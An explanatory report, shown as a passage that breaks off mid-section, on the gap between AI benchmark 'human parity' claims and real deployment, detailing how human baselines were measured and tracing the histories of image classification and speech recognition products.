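# How long AI takes to go from matching humans on a benchmark to widespread use

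## What counts as human parity, deployment and lag

Human parity means that an AI system scores at least as well as people on a particular test. Research groups have announced it many times since 2015, for sorting photographs, transcribing telephone calls, answering questions about a passage of text, reading medical images and, more recently, for samples of professional work. The time between an announcement and ordinary use, or between an announcement and the system doing the job alone, varies widely. People were using products for some tasks years before the announcement, while for other tasks people still do the job a decade later. Some of this variation comes from the tasks themselves, and some from which start and end dates are chosen.

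### Benchmarks, baselines and parity claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers train a system on one set of examples and score it on another, the test set, which should not include any of the training examples. ImageNet, the benchmark used for the 2015 claim about photographs, has a test set of 100,000 pictures, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, such as "cowboy boot" or a breed of dog. A system names five categories for each picture and makes an error if the right label is not among them. GoogLeNet, the winning entry in 2014, had an error rate of 6.7%.

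Whether 6.7% is good depends on how well people do. A human baseline is the score that particular people got on a benchmark under particular conditions. A parity claim is a published statement that a system has equalled or passed that baseline on a named benchmark. Popular charts reduce the baseline to a flat line. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets human performance at zero and each system's initial performance at minus 100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows the score of each year's best model as a percentage of the human score, so 105% means 5% better than people. The baseline may come from thousands of test takers or, as with ImageNet, from one person.

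Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed a picture beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example images for each. One annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, and got 5.1% wrong. Another practised on only 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong; in nearly half of those errors, the annotator had overlooked the right category. On the 204 images that both labelled, the human error falls to 2.4% if an image counts as correct whenever either annotator was right.

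*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) used 5.1% as the human error rate and reported the first published result to beat it, but added that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. If the field had used the less practised annotator's 12.0%, a 2013 entry with an 11.7% error rate would already have passed. With a baseline of 2.4%, parity would have come after 2015. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) criticises this sort of comparison and cites an image-classification claim that rested on a single annotator.

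Expertise can affect the human baseline even more than practice does. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that draws on exams in many subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports that unspecialised workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and estimates that experts would answer about 89.8% correctly. The expert estimate combines the 95th percentile of real exam takers, where such figures existed, with educated guesses where they did not. A model could score between those two figures for years, and a writer could truthfully call it better or worse than people throughout, depending on the baseline used.

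In speech transcription, human performance depends on how carefully people work. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words a transcriber gets wrong, drops or adds as a share of the words spoken. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) measured professionals' error rate under ordinary working conditions by adding the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly batch that a commercial vendor transcribed for Microsoft. The vendor's staff had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers, and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the company claimed parity.

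Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM doubted Microsoft's human error rates and measured again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They used three transcribers with good records, who listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague who checked their work. The best transcriber had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system, at 5.5% and 10.3%, beat both Microsoft's system and Microsoft's human transcribers, but IBM still declined to call that parity. Both measurements seem sound. Microsoft's is probably the better guide for a buyer of routine transcripts, and IBM's for someone who needs a court record. Extra care can't settle every disagreement, because some depend on judgement. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites an earlier study in which 95% of the disagreements between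 very careful transcribers were judgement calls.

One experiment can give several human scores, depending on how many people try each task, how many attempts they get and how researchers combine their answers. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles in coloured grids, where the solver infers a rule from a few examples. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the puzzles to 1,729 people for *H-ARC*. On the harder half, the average person solved 47.8% at the first attempt and 64.2% within three. About ten people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 98.8% of cases.

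The listed human panel score on the successor test, ARC-AGI-2, is 100%. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, explains that this means at least two people fully or partly solved each task, and that a figure comparable with the AI scores would be about 53%. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers first used the second-best human as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says they revised the scoring after finding that one unlucky early move could dominate a player's result.

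Pooling human results can change whether humans or AI score higher. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematicians 23 problems from its FrontierMath benchmark, with four and a half hours and internet access. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and the AI system o4-mini solved 22%, but that 35% were solved by at least one team. Pooling gave the humans eight attempts at each problem and the model one, so Epoch AI thought a fair human score lay between 19% and 35%.

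Sometimes people and systems do not answer the same questions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks on which systems had overtaken the human score. For six of the tasks, the human score came from a majority vote of five crowd workers on 100 test items, while the systems answered the full set. In one task, those 100 items were 3% of the test. Recorded pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across tasks, and low pay may well have reduced some of the human scores.

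Practice has improved since. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had, and how they recruited them. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of skill at designing research experiments, uses a demanding baseline: the best human attempt at each task. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two attempt each task. They had an AI model to write their code but could not use it to design experiments or interpret results, so the baseline measures experts working with some AI help.

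*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity statistically. Bilingual raters score human and machine translations from 0 to 100, and the machine is at parity if the scores show no statistically significant difference. Hassan and colleagues note that translations at parity can still contain errors, and that the result may not carry over to other languages or kinds of text. The definition also makes parity easier to claim with less data, because a small test is less likely than a large one to find a significant difference.

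### From a score to use

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which discussions of AI progress often conflate. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means developing products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to argue that diffusion is slow, but it is also useful to people who disagree with them.

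A parity claim is closest to invention, though it gives the date of a measurement, not of the method. A method can be in products for years before anyone compares it with people. The first product, meaning the first release in which paying customers or the public could use the capability, corresponds to innovation. Adoption has no single date because each household and office adopts separately, but one can date when diffusion reaches a certain level.

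Widespread use here means about 100 million regular users for a consumer feature, or half of the eligible cases or practitioners for professional work. These thresholds are conventions, and other round numbers would serve. Where nobody has published such a count, this report uses the nearest measured share and gives its year. For example, if the only survey found that a third of practitioners used a tool, the report records one third. The consumer threshold counts regular users because, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist, availability is different from use, and people who use a tool can use it very little. They mention a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

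Substitution is a further stage, in which the system does a task in place of someone who used to do it, without a person checking each result. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a property of the application, which may augment or replace labour, rather than as a step in their sequence. It still needs its own date because diffusion could be complete without any substitution. For example, every radiologist in a country could read scans with the help of software without the software replacing any of them.

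### The lag as a subtraction

The deployment lag is the difference between two dates:

deployment lag = date of a stated deployment stage − date of the parity claim

The lag is negative when deployment came first. Any statement of the lag has to include the stage. For example, suppose that software for reading photographed receipts had the following history.

| Event | Year | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a benchmark of receipts | 2012 | none |
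| A phone app that reads receipts goes on sale (first product) | 2014 | −2 years |
| A system equals the score of office clerks (parity claim) | 2016 | starting point |
| The feature passes 100 million regular users (widespread use) | 2017 | +1 year |
| Firms pay expense claims with nobody checking each receipt (substitution) | 2024 | +8 years |

All three lags are correct. The app could sell in 2014 because its users corrected wrong amounts by hand, and a tool that is right most of the time still saves typing. When a system pays out money unchecked, no user corrects its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call for more research on what they call the innovation-diffusion lag, measure it from the product instead of the parity claim. On the figures above, their lag to widespread use would be three years.

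Suppose the clerks of 2016 had worked at their normal speed, and another laboratory had tested careful bookkeepers, whose score no system matched until 2019. The product's history would be the same, but the lags measured from 2019 would be −5, −2 and +5 years, and widespread use would come before parity. A different baseline shifts all the lags by the same amount but doesn't change the ten years between first product and substitution. The interval between two deployment stages is therefore more reliable than the lag between either stage and a parity claim.

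### Two traps in a sample of lags

Some capabilities have reached parity but not the deployment stage in question, so they have no end date yet. Leaving them out makes deployment look faster than it is. In an invented example, five capabilities all had parity claims in December 2016. Three came into widespread use after one, three and five years, and two had still not done so in December 2026. The finished cases average three years. The open cases have each lasted at least ten, so the average for all five cannot be less than 5.8. Statisticians call the open cases censored and enter them as "at least ten years". The median of the five is five years however long the open cases take, which is a good reason to prefer it here. The same problem distorts comparisons between periods. By December 2026, a finished lag for a claim from December 2024 can be two years at most, so a table of finished cases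 will show deployment speeding up whether or not it is.

Famous parity claims are also a poor sample of the work that people do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks step by step in software, against 1,016 American occupations. The benchmarks' 72,342 tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Law made up 0.3% of the examples and management 1.4%, although 88% of management work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to researchers building tests where they can state the task briefly and check the answer easily.

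It is hard to say whether including only tasks on which AI has been measured against people makes the lags look shorter or longer. A task with checkable answers may be easier to turn into a product, which would make the famous cases unusually quick. But a product that nobody measured against people has no parity date, so it is left out of the sample even if it spread quickly.

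## Image classification, 2012 to 2016: products that arrived before parity

Google let its users search their own photographs by content in May 2013. In February 2015, 21 months later, a research group reported the first ImageNet score better than a trained person's. The product therefore did not depend on parity. Later experiments cast doubt on the parity claim, which held for one scoring rule and one set of pictures but not for others.

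### The contest and its human competitor

ImageNet contains over 14 million pictures. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with about 1.2 million training pictures. Each picture had one official label, though many showed several things. A photograph labelled "desk" might also contain a laptop, a mouse and a coffee mug. Top-5 error makes up for this by allowing five guesses per picture, but it also makes some distinctions trivial. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that the labels include five kinds of turtle, so a system that cannot tell turtles apart can name all five and still be marked correct.

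The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 a University of Toronto team cut it to 16.4% with AlexNet, a convolutional neural network. Such networks learn small visual patterns from examples and combine them into larger ones layer by layer. The winning rate fell to 6.7% with GoogLeNet in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

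The 5.1% human error rate came from a practised annotator, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who described the work in a blog post, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. GoogLeNet misclassified 6.8% of the same images, so Karpathy was still ahead in 2014.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different mistakes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* attributes 37% of Karpathy's errors to confusing similar species and breeds (the category list has more than 120 kinds of dog) and another 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. Only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors came from confusing similar species or breeds. It did badly on photographs altered with a filter and on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, which accounted for 21% of its errors and none of Karpathy's. Much of the human error rate therefore measures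 knowledge of dog breeds and of the category list, which someone looking for holiday pictures of a dog doesn't need.

The human baseline is also imprecise. Karpathy's 5.1% error rate comes from a sample of 1,500 pictures, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. A system with a 4.94% error rate has beaten the published number, but the difference is too small to show whether the system is more accurate than Karpathy.

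The forecasting research group AI Impacts tested untrained people for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Five people, staff and their friends, tried the task with no time limit. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, or 19% error, a level AlexNet had passed in 2012. On this timeline, image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level and three more to reach Karpathy's. Five people are a weak sample, but AlexNet's margin over their median is much wider than the 2015 margin over Karpathy.

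### The network that scored 4.94%

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research, made two technical changes. One concerns the activation function. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the sum, y, through a simple function before handing it to the next layer. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. He and colleagues let a fraction of the negative sum through:

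f(y) = y if y is positive, and a × y otherwise

The network learns the coefficient a during training, along with its weights. If a is fixed at zero, the function is the ordinary rectified linear unit. In a 14-layer test network, learning a reduced top-5 error from 13.34% to 12.75% with almost no extra computation.

The other change was to the random weights that training starts from. If a unit has n inputs and the weights have variance V, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about ½ × n × V, with the ½ arising because the rectifier discards negative sums. An earlier method, which didn't account for the rectifier, set V to 1/n, so the variance halved at every layer and would shrink about a billionfold over 30 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues set V to 2/n, which keeps the variance steady. This allowed them to train a 30-layer network that did not learn at all with the earlier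 method.

Neither change explains most of the record. The 30-layer network was less accurate than the 14-layer one, so being able to train it brought no direct gain. In a large 19-layer network, the new activation function reduced error only from 6.51% to 6.28%. A deeper network with more units in each layer reached 5.71%, the best result for any single network but still worse than Karpathy's. The researchers reached 4.94% by combining the outputs of six networks. Training the largest took three to four weeks on eight graphics processors.

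AI Impacts and *Introduction to Computer Vision* both credit a different Microsoft network, ResNet, as the first to beat the human error rate. But Kaiming He and colleagues published ResNet in December 2015, ten months after the 4.94% result, so the parity claim should be dated to February 2015.

### Photo search and photo descriptions

The first product launched on 23 May 2013. Kulick (2013), in *Finding your photos more easily with Google Search*, announced that people could search their photographs on Google+, Google's social network, for general concepts such as sunsets, food and flowers, without having labelled anything. The search worked in English for signed-in users.

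According to *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), Google's engineers built networks similar to AlexNet after it won the ImageNet contest in October 2012, and found that these had double the average precision of the other methods they had tried. The company acquired the rights to the technology and launched its photo search in a little over six months. Rosenberg wrote that the average toddler still understood photographs better than the most powerful computers, and that computer vision was nowhere near solved.

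Google Photos, a separate app with the same kind of search, followed on 28 May 2015. Sabharwal (2015) promised in *Picture this* that users would not have to tag or label any of their pictures. Perry (2015) reported in *11 things to know about Google Photos* that the app had more than 100 million monthly users by 20 October, and Fortune (2016) reported 200 million the following May.

The first product came 21 months before February 2015, and widespread use came 8 months after. The second figure is less certain because Google counted everyone who used the app, and many people probably came for its free, unlimited storage and seldom searched. If so, photo search itself reached 100 million regular users somewhat later.

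The first lag is negative partly because photo search replaced scrolling. Hardly anyone labeled thousands of family photographs by hand, and nobody paid a professional to do it. A search that found most of the beach pictures was an improvement even if it missed some and included a few deserts. The user could see a wrong result at once and ignore it. There is no date for substitution because no worker did the task before.

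Google could also choose which categories its system used and which pictures it labelled. An ImageNet entry must classify every test picture into the organisers' categories. For photo search, Google's engineers began with about 2,000 categories drawn from popular labels on Google+, and kept only the 1,100 that the system recognised most precisely. If the system had low confidence about a picture, it could leave it untagged, and the user would not find it by searching for what it showed. The engineers also trained the system on 5,000 pictures per category, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. The remaining errors tended to be ones a person might make, such as mistaking a goat for a dog.

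The order of events also reflects when researchers measured human performance. Google's product came seven months after the method proved effective in the 2012 contest, but researchers didn't establish the human baseline until 2014.

On 5 April 2016, after ten months of engineering work, Facebook launched automatic alternative text, which took on a harder version of the task by generating a description of a photograph for a blind person's screen reader to speak aloud. Facebook (2016) called the technology "nascent" and offered it first in English on Apple's mobile devices. Existing services relied on friends or volunteers to describe pictures, and they were too slow to cover the number that people posted. The launch came 14 months after the parity claim, but nothing suggests that Facebook was waiting for that claim.

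A blind user cannot check a description against the picture, so Facebook was more cautious than Google. Crowe (2016), in *Facebook AI Describes Photos to Blind Users*, reported a minimum precision of 0.8 for each concept, meaning that each tag had to be correct for at least four in five of the photographs that received it. At that standard the system found at least one concept in just over half of photographs. Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) says the upgraded list had over 1,200 concepts, more than ten times as many as in 2016. The original list was therefore about a tenth the length of Google's in 2013. In 2021 Facebook still began each description with "May be" and left out concepts that the system could not identify reliably.

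The American Foundation for the Blind's *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text* quotes an engineer explaining that Facebook's software processed every uploaded photo but generated descriptions only for people using screen readers. A threshold of 100 million regular users is a poor fit for a feature with such a specific audience.

### The 2015 mislabelling

In June 2015, a month after Google Photos launched, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label, which it described as an immediate measure while it worked on a longer-term fix. When Wired tested the app in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still found nothing, even in collections with many photos of them. The New York Times ran a similar test in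 2023 and could not find gorillas in Google's app or Apple's. Google had done something similar in 2013, when it dropped the categories that its system could not recognise precisely enough. Removing the label prevented the insult from recurring, but it didn't show that Google had a system it trusted to apply the label correctly.

An average error rate can hide serious failures. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reports an average error of 4.94%, but its system made no errors in 113 categories and had error rates of 49% for letter openers and 38% for spotlights. Each category is one of a thousand, so it barely affects the average. ImageNet's categories are also almost entirely objects and animals, and the contest did not report results by the race of people in the pictures. A system could therefore have done much worse on photographs of Black people without any change in its published score.

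Top-5 error also gives every mistake the same weight. Calling a donkey a dog counts the same as calling a person a gorilla, although only the second is a serious harm. A test set can also miss rare errors that are certain to happen at scale. If a mistake affects one photograph in a million, a test set of 100,000 would probably not contain a single case, but a service with 100 million users who each stored 100 photographs would have about 10,000.

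### New pictures, better-trained people and practical tasks

Researchers had tuned their systems against the same ImageNet pictures for years, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set as much like the first as they could. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in a similar period, had workers on the same crowdsourcing site check them using the original instructions, and ended with 10,000 new images.

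Every system did worse on the new set. The best fell from 83% to 72% when allowed one guess, and from 96% to 90% when allowed five. In top-5 terms, the loss was equal to about five years of progress in the contest. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, however, and a straight line describes the relation between old and new scores well:

accuracy on new images = 1.11 × accuracy on original images − 20.2 percentage points

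A system that scored 60% on the original set would score about 46% on the new one, and a system at 80% would score about 69%. Later systems lost slightly less than earlier ones, so researchers had not merely been fitting their systems to the old pictures, which would have hurt the later, more heavily tuned systems most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were a little harder, and they could restore the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Small choices in how workers filter pictures can therefore move scores by more than ten points, which weakens a parity claim based on a margin of 0.16 points.

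Shankar and colleagues spent over a year testing whether people would also find the new pictures harder. Three of them first reviewed every label that 72 published systems had proposed for about 40,000 pictures, and marked each as right or wrong. About 18% of the original pictures had more than one correct label. The reviewers then scored a single guess as correct if it matched any of the picture's correct labels. This rule is fairer than comparing one guess with one official label, and stricter than allowing five guesses.

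Five people then trained for about two months. They practised on the breeds and species they found hardest, used a 400-page labelling guide and got advice from a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 pictures, half from the original set and half from the new one, which took a median of 36 hours.

| Accuracy, counting any correct label | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | 95.5% | 89.6% |
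| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person with the best score on the original images | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best system, objects only | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| The same person, objects only | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the new pictures, all five people scored within about one percentage point of their original result, while the systems scored five to eight points lower. Even the lowest-scoring person beat the best system on the new set. People made most of their errors on animals. Of the ten pictures that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. The 27 pictures that all 72 systems got wrong included one of a cup and one of a nail.

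Shankar and colleagues estimate that their five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the systems of early 2015. By this measure the 2015 claim was about five years premature. Only the newest systems of 2020 roughly matched the best person, and only on the original pictures. All five labellers helped write the study, and three had seen the test pictures months before, but one of the two who had not seen them got the top score on the original set. A more reasonable objection is that hardly anyone would prepare so thoroughly to name what is in a photograph. AI Impacts measured how well people do without that effort.

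The choice between these baselines changes the sign of the lag:

| Human baseline | When a system reached it | Lag to first product (May 2013) | Lag to widespread use (October 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people (AI Impacts) | October 2012 | +7 months | +3 years |
| Karpathy | February 2015 | −21 months | +8 months |
| Best of five trained people (Shankar and colleagues) | About 2020 | About −7 years | About −5 years |

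The untrained human baseline seems the most relevant to a consumer deciding whether to use photo search. By that baseline, a product arrived seven months after parity, which makes this case look quite ordinary. Most accounts use Karpathy's score because it was the published one.

A developer with a practical problem would care less about human scores than about whether systems that did better on ImageNet also did better on the developer's own task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* by adapting 19 systems, from AlexNet to recent designs, to each of six image datasets that specialists had collected for specific purposes. The tasks included naming animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras, identifying diseases of cassava leaves, classifying satellite images and detecting eye disease.

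Across the whole range, systems that scored higher on ImageNet generally scored higher on the six other tasks, but the relation was weak among those already above 70% on ImageNet (with one guess). Among these, ten extra points on ImageNet were associated with 2.9 more points on pictures of proteins in cells, 1.1 on the wildlife photographs, and half a point or less on the other four tasks. To check whether the tasks simply had no room left for improvement, Fang and colleagues compared their scores with the winning entries in public competitions on the same data. The eye-disease task still had room, since more varied training pictures and extra data raised scores when newer network designs did not.

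Fang and colleagues place the change after VGG, a 2014 network with a top-5 error of 7.3%. The human baseline, Karpathy's 5.1%, is therefore in the range where further ImageNet gains had stopped helping much on most of these tasks. The big practical step was the move to convolutional networks in 2012, and Google had a product using them within months. Passing Karpathy's score in 2015 did not lead to a comparable set of uses. However, six datasets are a small sample, and earlier work by Kornblith had found steady gains on pictures collected from the web, which are closer to what people keep in a photo app.

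### ImageNet up to 2026

After the contest ended, much of the work on ImageNet went into correcting its labels. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five raters assessed each proposed label for the 50,000 validation pictures. The project kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and discarded the other 3,163 pictures, for which no proposed label was accepted. By 2022 the best systems scored above 97% on a version of the test that accepts several labels, about the same as the best person in the Shankar study, though the systems and the person were tested on different sets of pictures. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the answers still marked wrong and found that nearly half were correct, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

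In 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision* treats ImageNet classification as a finished benchmark. General-purpose AI models now answer questions about photographs in sentences, so a score for choosing among 1,000 fixed labels measures only a small part of what people use image recognition for.

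## Speech recognition: voice assistants before the 2016 parity claim, transcription after it

As with photo search, voice assistants came out years before the claim of human parity. Apple introduced Siri in 2011, and Amazon followed with the Echo speaker in 2014. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its software transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers did.

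Speech recognition came into wide use for transcription after the parity claim. Firms were already paying people for transcripts, and in a test in early 2022, more than five years after Microsoft's announcement, the best commercial software was about as accurate as the better human services. Transcription uses much the same technology as voice assistants, but errors matter more in a transcript. Someone who asks a speaker for a song and hears the wrong one can ask again, while someone reading the transcript of a call they did not hear may never notice a wrong word.

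### Counting wrong words

The formula for the word error rate counts replaced words as substitutions and dropped ones as deletions:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) gives the example of a system that transcribes "please open the windows" as "open a window". The system drops one word and replaces two, making three errors in four spoken words, so its error rate is 75%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words that nobody said.

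Word error rate counts all errors equally, whatever the words mean. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), the speech researcher Awni Hannun gives the example "let's meet up Tuesday". Writing "today" for "Tuesday" and leaving out "up" each count as one error, but only the first ruins the appointment. An error rate of 5% means about one wrong word in 20. An average English sentence is roughly that long, so in the worst case every sentence would contain a mistake.

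Progress on Switchboard, the set of calls between strangers, was slow for a long time. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), a good system had an error rate of 43% in 1995 and 19.3% in 2000. The rate stalled at around 15% in the mid-2000s until neural networks brought it down, and IBM's own system reached 8.0% in 2015.

For years, researchers put the human error rate at 4%. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft could trace this figure only to a reference to a "personal communication". Better measurements came from a different set of calls, on which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. IBM's 2015 system might already have matched the quick transcribers, but Microsoft's 2016 system would still have fallen short of the old 4% figure.

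### Voice commands and voicemail, 2009 to 2015

Google began turning voicemail messages into text in 2009, using a statistical method that had been standard for decades. In August 2012 it announced that Android phones with the new Jelly Bean software recognised speech with a neural network. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, wrote that the neural network had cut errors by over 20%, and that Google was giving it to users before presenting the research at a conference the following month.

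The conference paper was Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. A speech recogniser of this type cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, one every hundredth of a second, and estimates which speech sound each frame belongs to. Other parts of the system then assemble the sounds into likely words. Jaitly and colleagues used a neural network to identify the sounds. It took in 11 frames at a time and assigned the middle one to one of 7,969 fine-grained sound categories. They trained it on nearly 6,000 hours of spoken searches and dictation from phones.

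A neural network cut Google's error rate on spoken searches from 16.0% to 12.3%, and a similar network cut it on YouTube videos from 52.3% to 47.6%. The method still got nearly half the words wrong in videos, but about one in eight in spoken searches, which Google considered good enough for its phones.

Microsoft's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* describes a similar change on Windows Phone. Amazon launched the Echo in November 2014 for $199, by invitation only. Fortune's *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa* (2014) listed typical requests, such as playing music by a named singer, adding ice cream to a shopping list, or asking how many ounces are in a pound. In September 2015, Sak, Senior and colleagues announced better neural networks for spoken searches (*Google voice search*).

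Short requests like these are easier to get right than conversation. The system can use information that a human transcriber doesn't have, such as the names in the user's contact list or, for directions, the user's location. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, notes that voice assistants often detect and correct recognition errors before acting on a request, and that people may complete a task without trouble at an error rate of 15% if the wrong words don't matter to the task. Stephenson of Deepgram, which sells speech recognition, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that customers could get value from an error rate of 25% or less. Deepgram has an interest in saying so, but the early history of voice search fits the claim reasonably well.

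The voicemail service does not fit a simple split between commands and transcription, because it produced transcripts seven years before Microsoft's parity claim. Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, reports that Google rebuilt the service with neural networks in 2015 and roughly halved its error rate. People were already using the service before that improvement. Even a rough transcript helps them decide whether to listen to a message, and they can play the recording if in doubt.

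Google also took three years to extend neural networks from its phones to voicemail transcription. A shortage of training data may explain part of the delay. Google had only a small set of donated voicemails that it could transcribe by hand. It asked users to donate more in bulk and promised that nobody would listen to the messages. The engineers then had the software transcribe them, retrained it on the results, and repeated the process. At one stage the software mistook speech for noise and skipped whole passages, and retraining on its own output reinforced the error.

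### The claim of October 2016

The Chinese company Baidu made a similar claim before Microsoft. In 2015 its researchers compared their Deep Speech 2 system with crowd workers at transcribing people reading aloud. McGuire gives the error rates on a set of audiobooks as 5.33% for the software and 5.83% for the workers. If parity were dated from that result, Siri and the Echo would still have come first, but by about a year less.

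Conversation is harder to transcribe than reading aloud, because people hesitate, interrupt and correct themselves. In Microsoft's *Historic Achievement*, the company's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, said the company had "reached human parity" on this kind of speech. The announcement gave the system's error rate on Switchboard as 5.9%, down from 6.3% a month earlier. In the revised paper, the rate is 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for the professional transcribers, and the system also narrowly beats them on CallHome, the calls between friends and relatives.

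For the professional transcripts, one person typed each recording from scratch and another listened again and corrected the text. They worked from short clips of one side of the phone call at a time, as the software did. This made the voices easier to separate but removed context that might have helped with unfamiliar words.

Each test contains about 21,000 words, so the Switchboard margin of 0.1 percentage points is about 20 words. The software often wrote "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on talking, where the speaker had said "uh", which signals that the speaker wants to continue. This mistake accounted for about 0.2 points of the software's error rate, more than the Switchboard margin. People rarely confuse the two, and the software may do so because of inconsistent labelling in the transcripts that Microsoft used for training.

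No single model in Microsoft's system matched the human transcribers. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports individual error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard and 12.2% to 17.0% on CallHome. Microsoft reached 5.8% and 11.0% by combining the models, which works because different models tend to make different mistakes. Each model separately produced up to 500 candidate transcripts of every utterance. Language models, which estimate how likely a sequence of words is, then rescored the candidates. Finally, the system lined up the candidates from all the models and chose the word with the most weighted support at each position.

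It also multiplies the computing required. On a graphics processor, each of the main types of model took between 1.2 and 1.4 minutes to transcribe one minute of speech, before the additional language models and the final vote. Beaver's figure for the speed of the parity system, 1.38 times the length of the audio, covers only one component. On an ordinary processor, just identifying the sounds in a minute of speech took 11.7 minutes with one of the newer networks, compared with about three seconds for a simpler one.

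A year after the announcement, Hannun's *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* described the recent gains on conversational speech as "not deployable". Hannun estimated that combining models takes two to eight times the computing for a 1% or 2% reduction in errors, which is rarely worthwhile. Delay was the other obstacle, because the best systems used networks that process an utterance both forwards and backwards, so they could not finish until the speaker had stopped. Products may have only tens of milliseconds to produce the text after that, since transcribing a request is usually just the first step in answering it. Hannun expected this to change, because slow but accurate methods have often become fast later.

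The announcement said that the work would improve Microsoft's Cortana assistant, the Xbox, and instant transcription tools. It also said that the researchers were still working on recognizing speech in noisy places, telling speakers apart, and coping with different accents and ages.

### IBM's careful transcribers and Microsoft's reply

Saon and colleagues at IBM challenged the human error rates in 2017, when their best transcriber had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Their transcribers spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio, and the senior colleague who checked their work spent up to two more minutes. The journalist who covered Microsoft's system in Xconomy's *Microsoft Can Recognize Speech as Well as Humans on Switchboard Task* took 2.6 minutes to transcribe each minute of an interview. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could also hear the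 whole conversation, which may have helped most with the family calls in CallHome.

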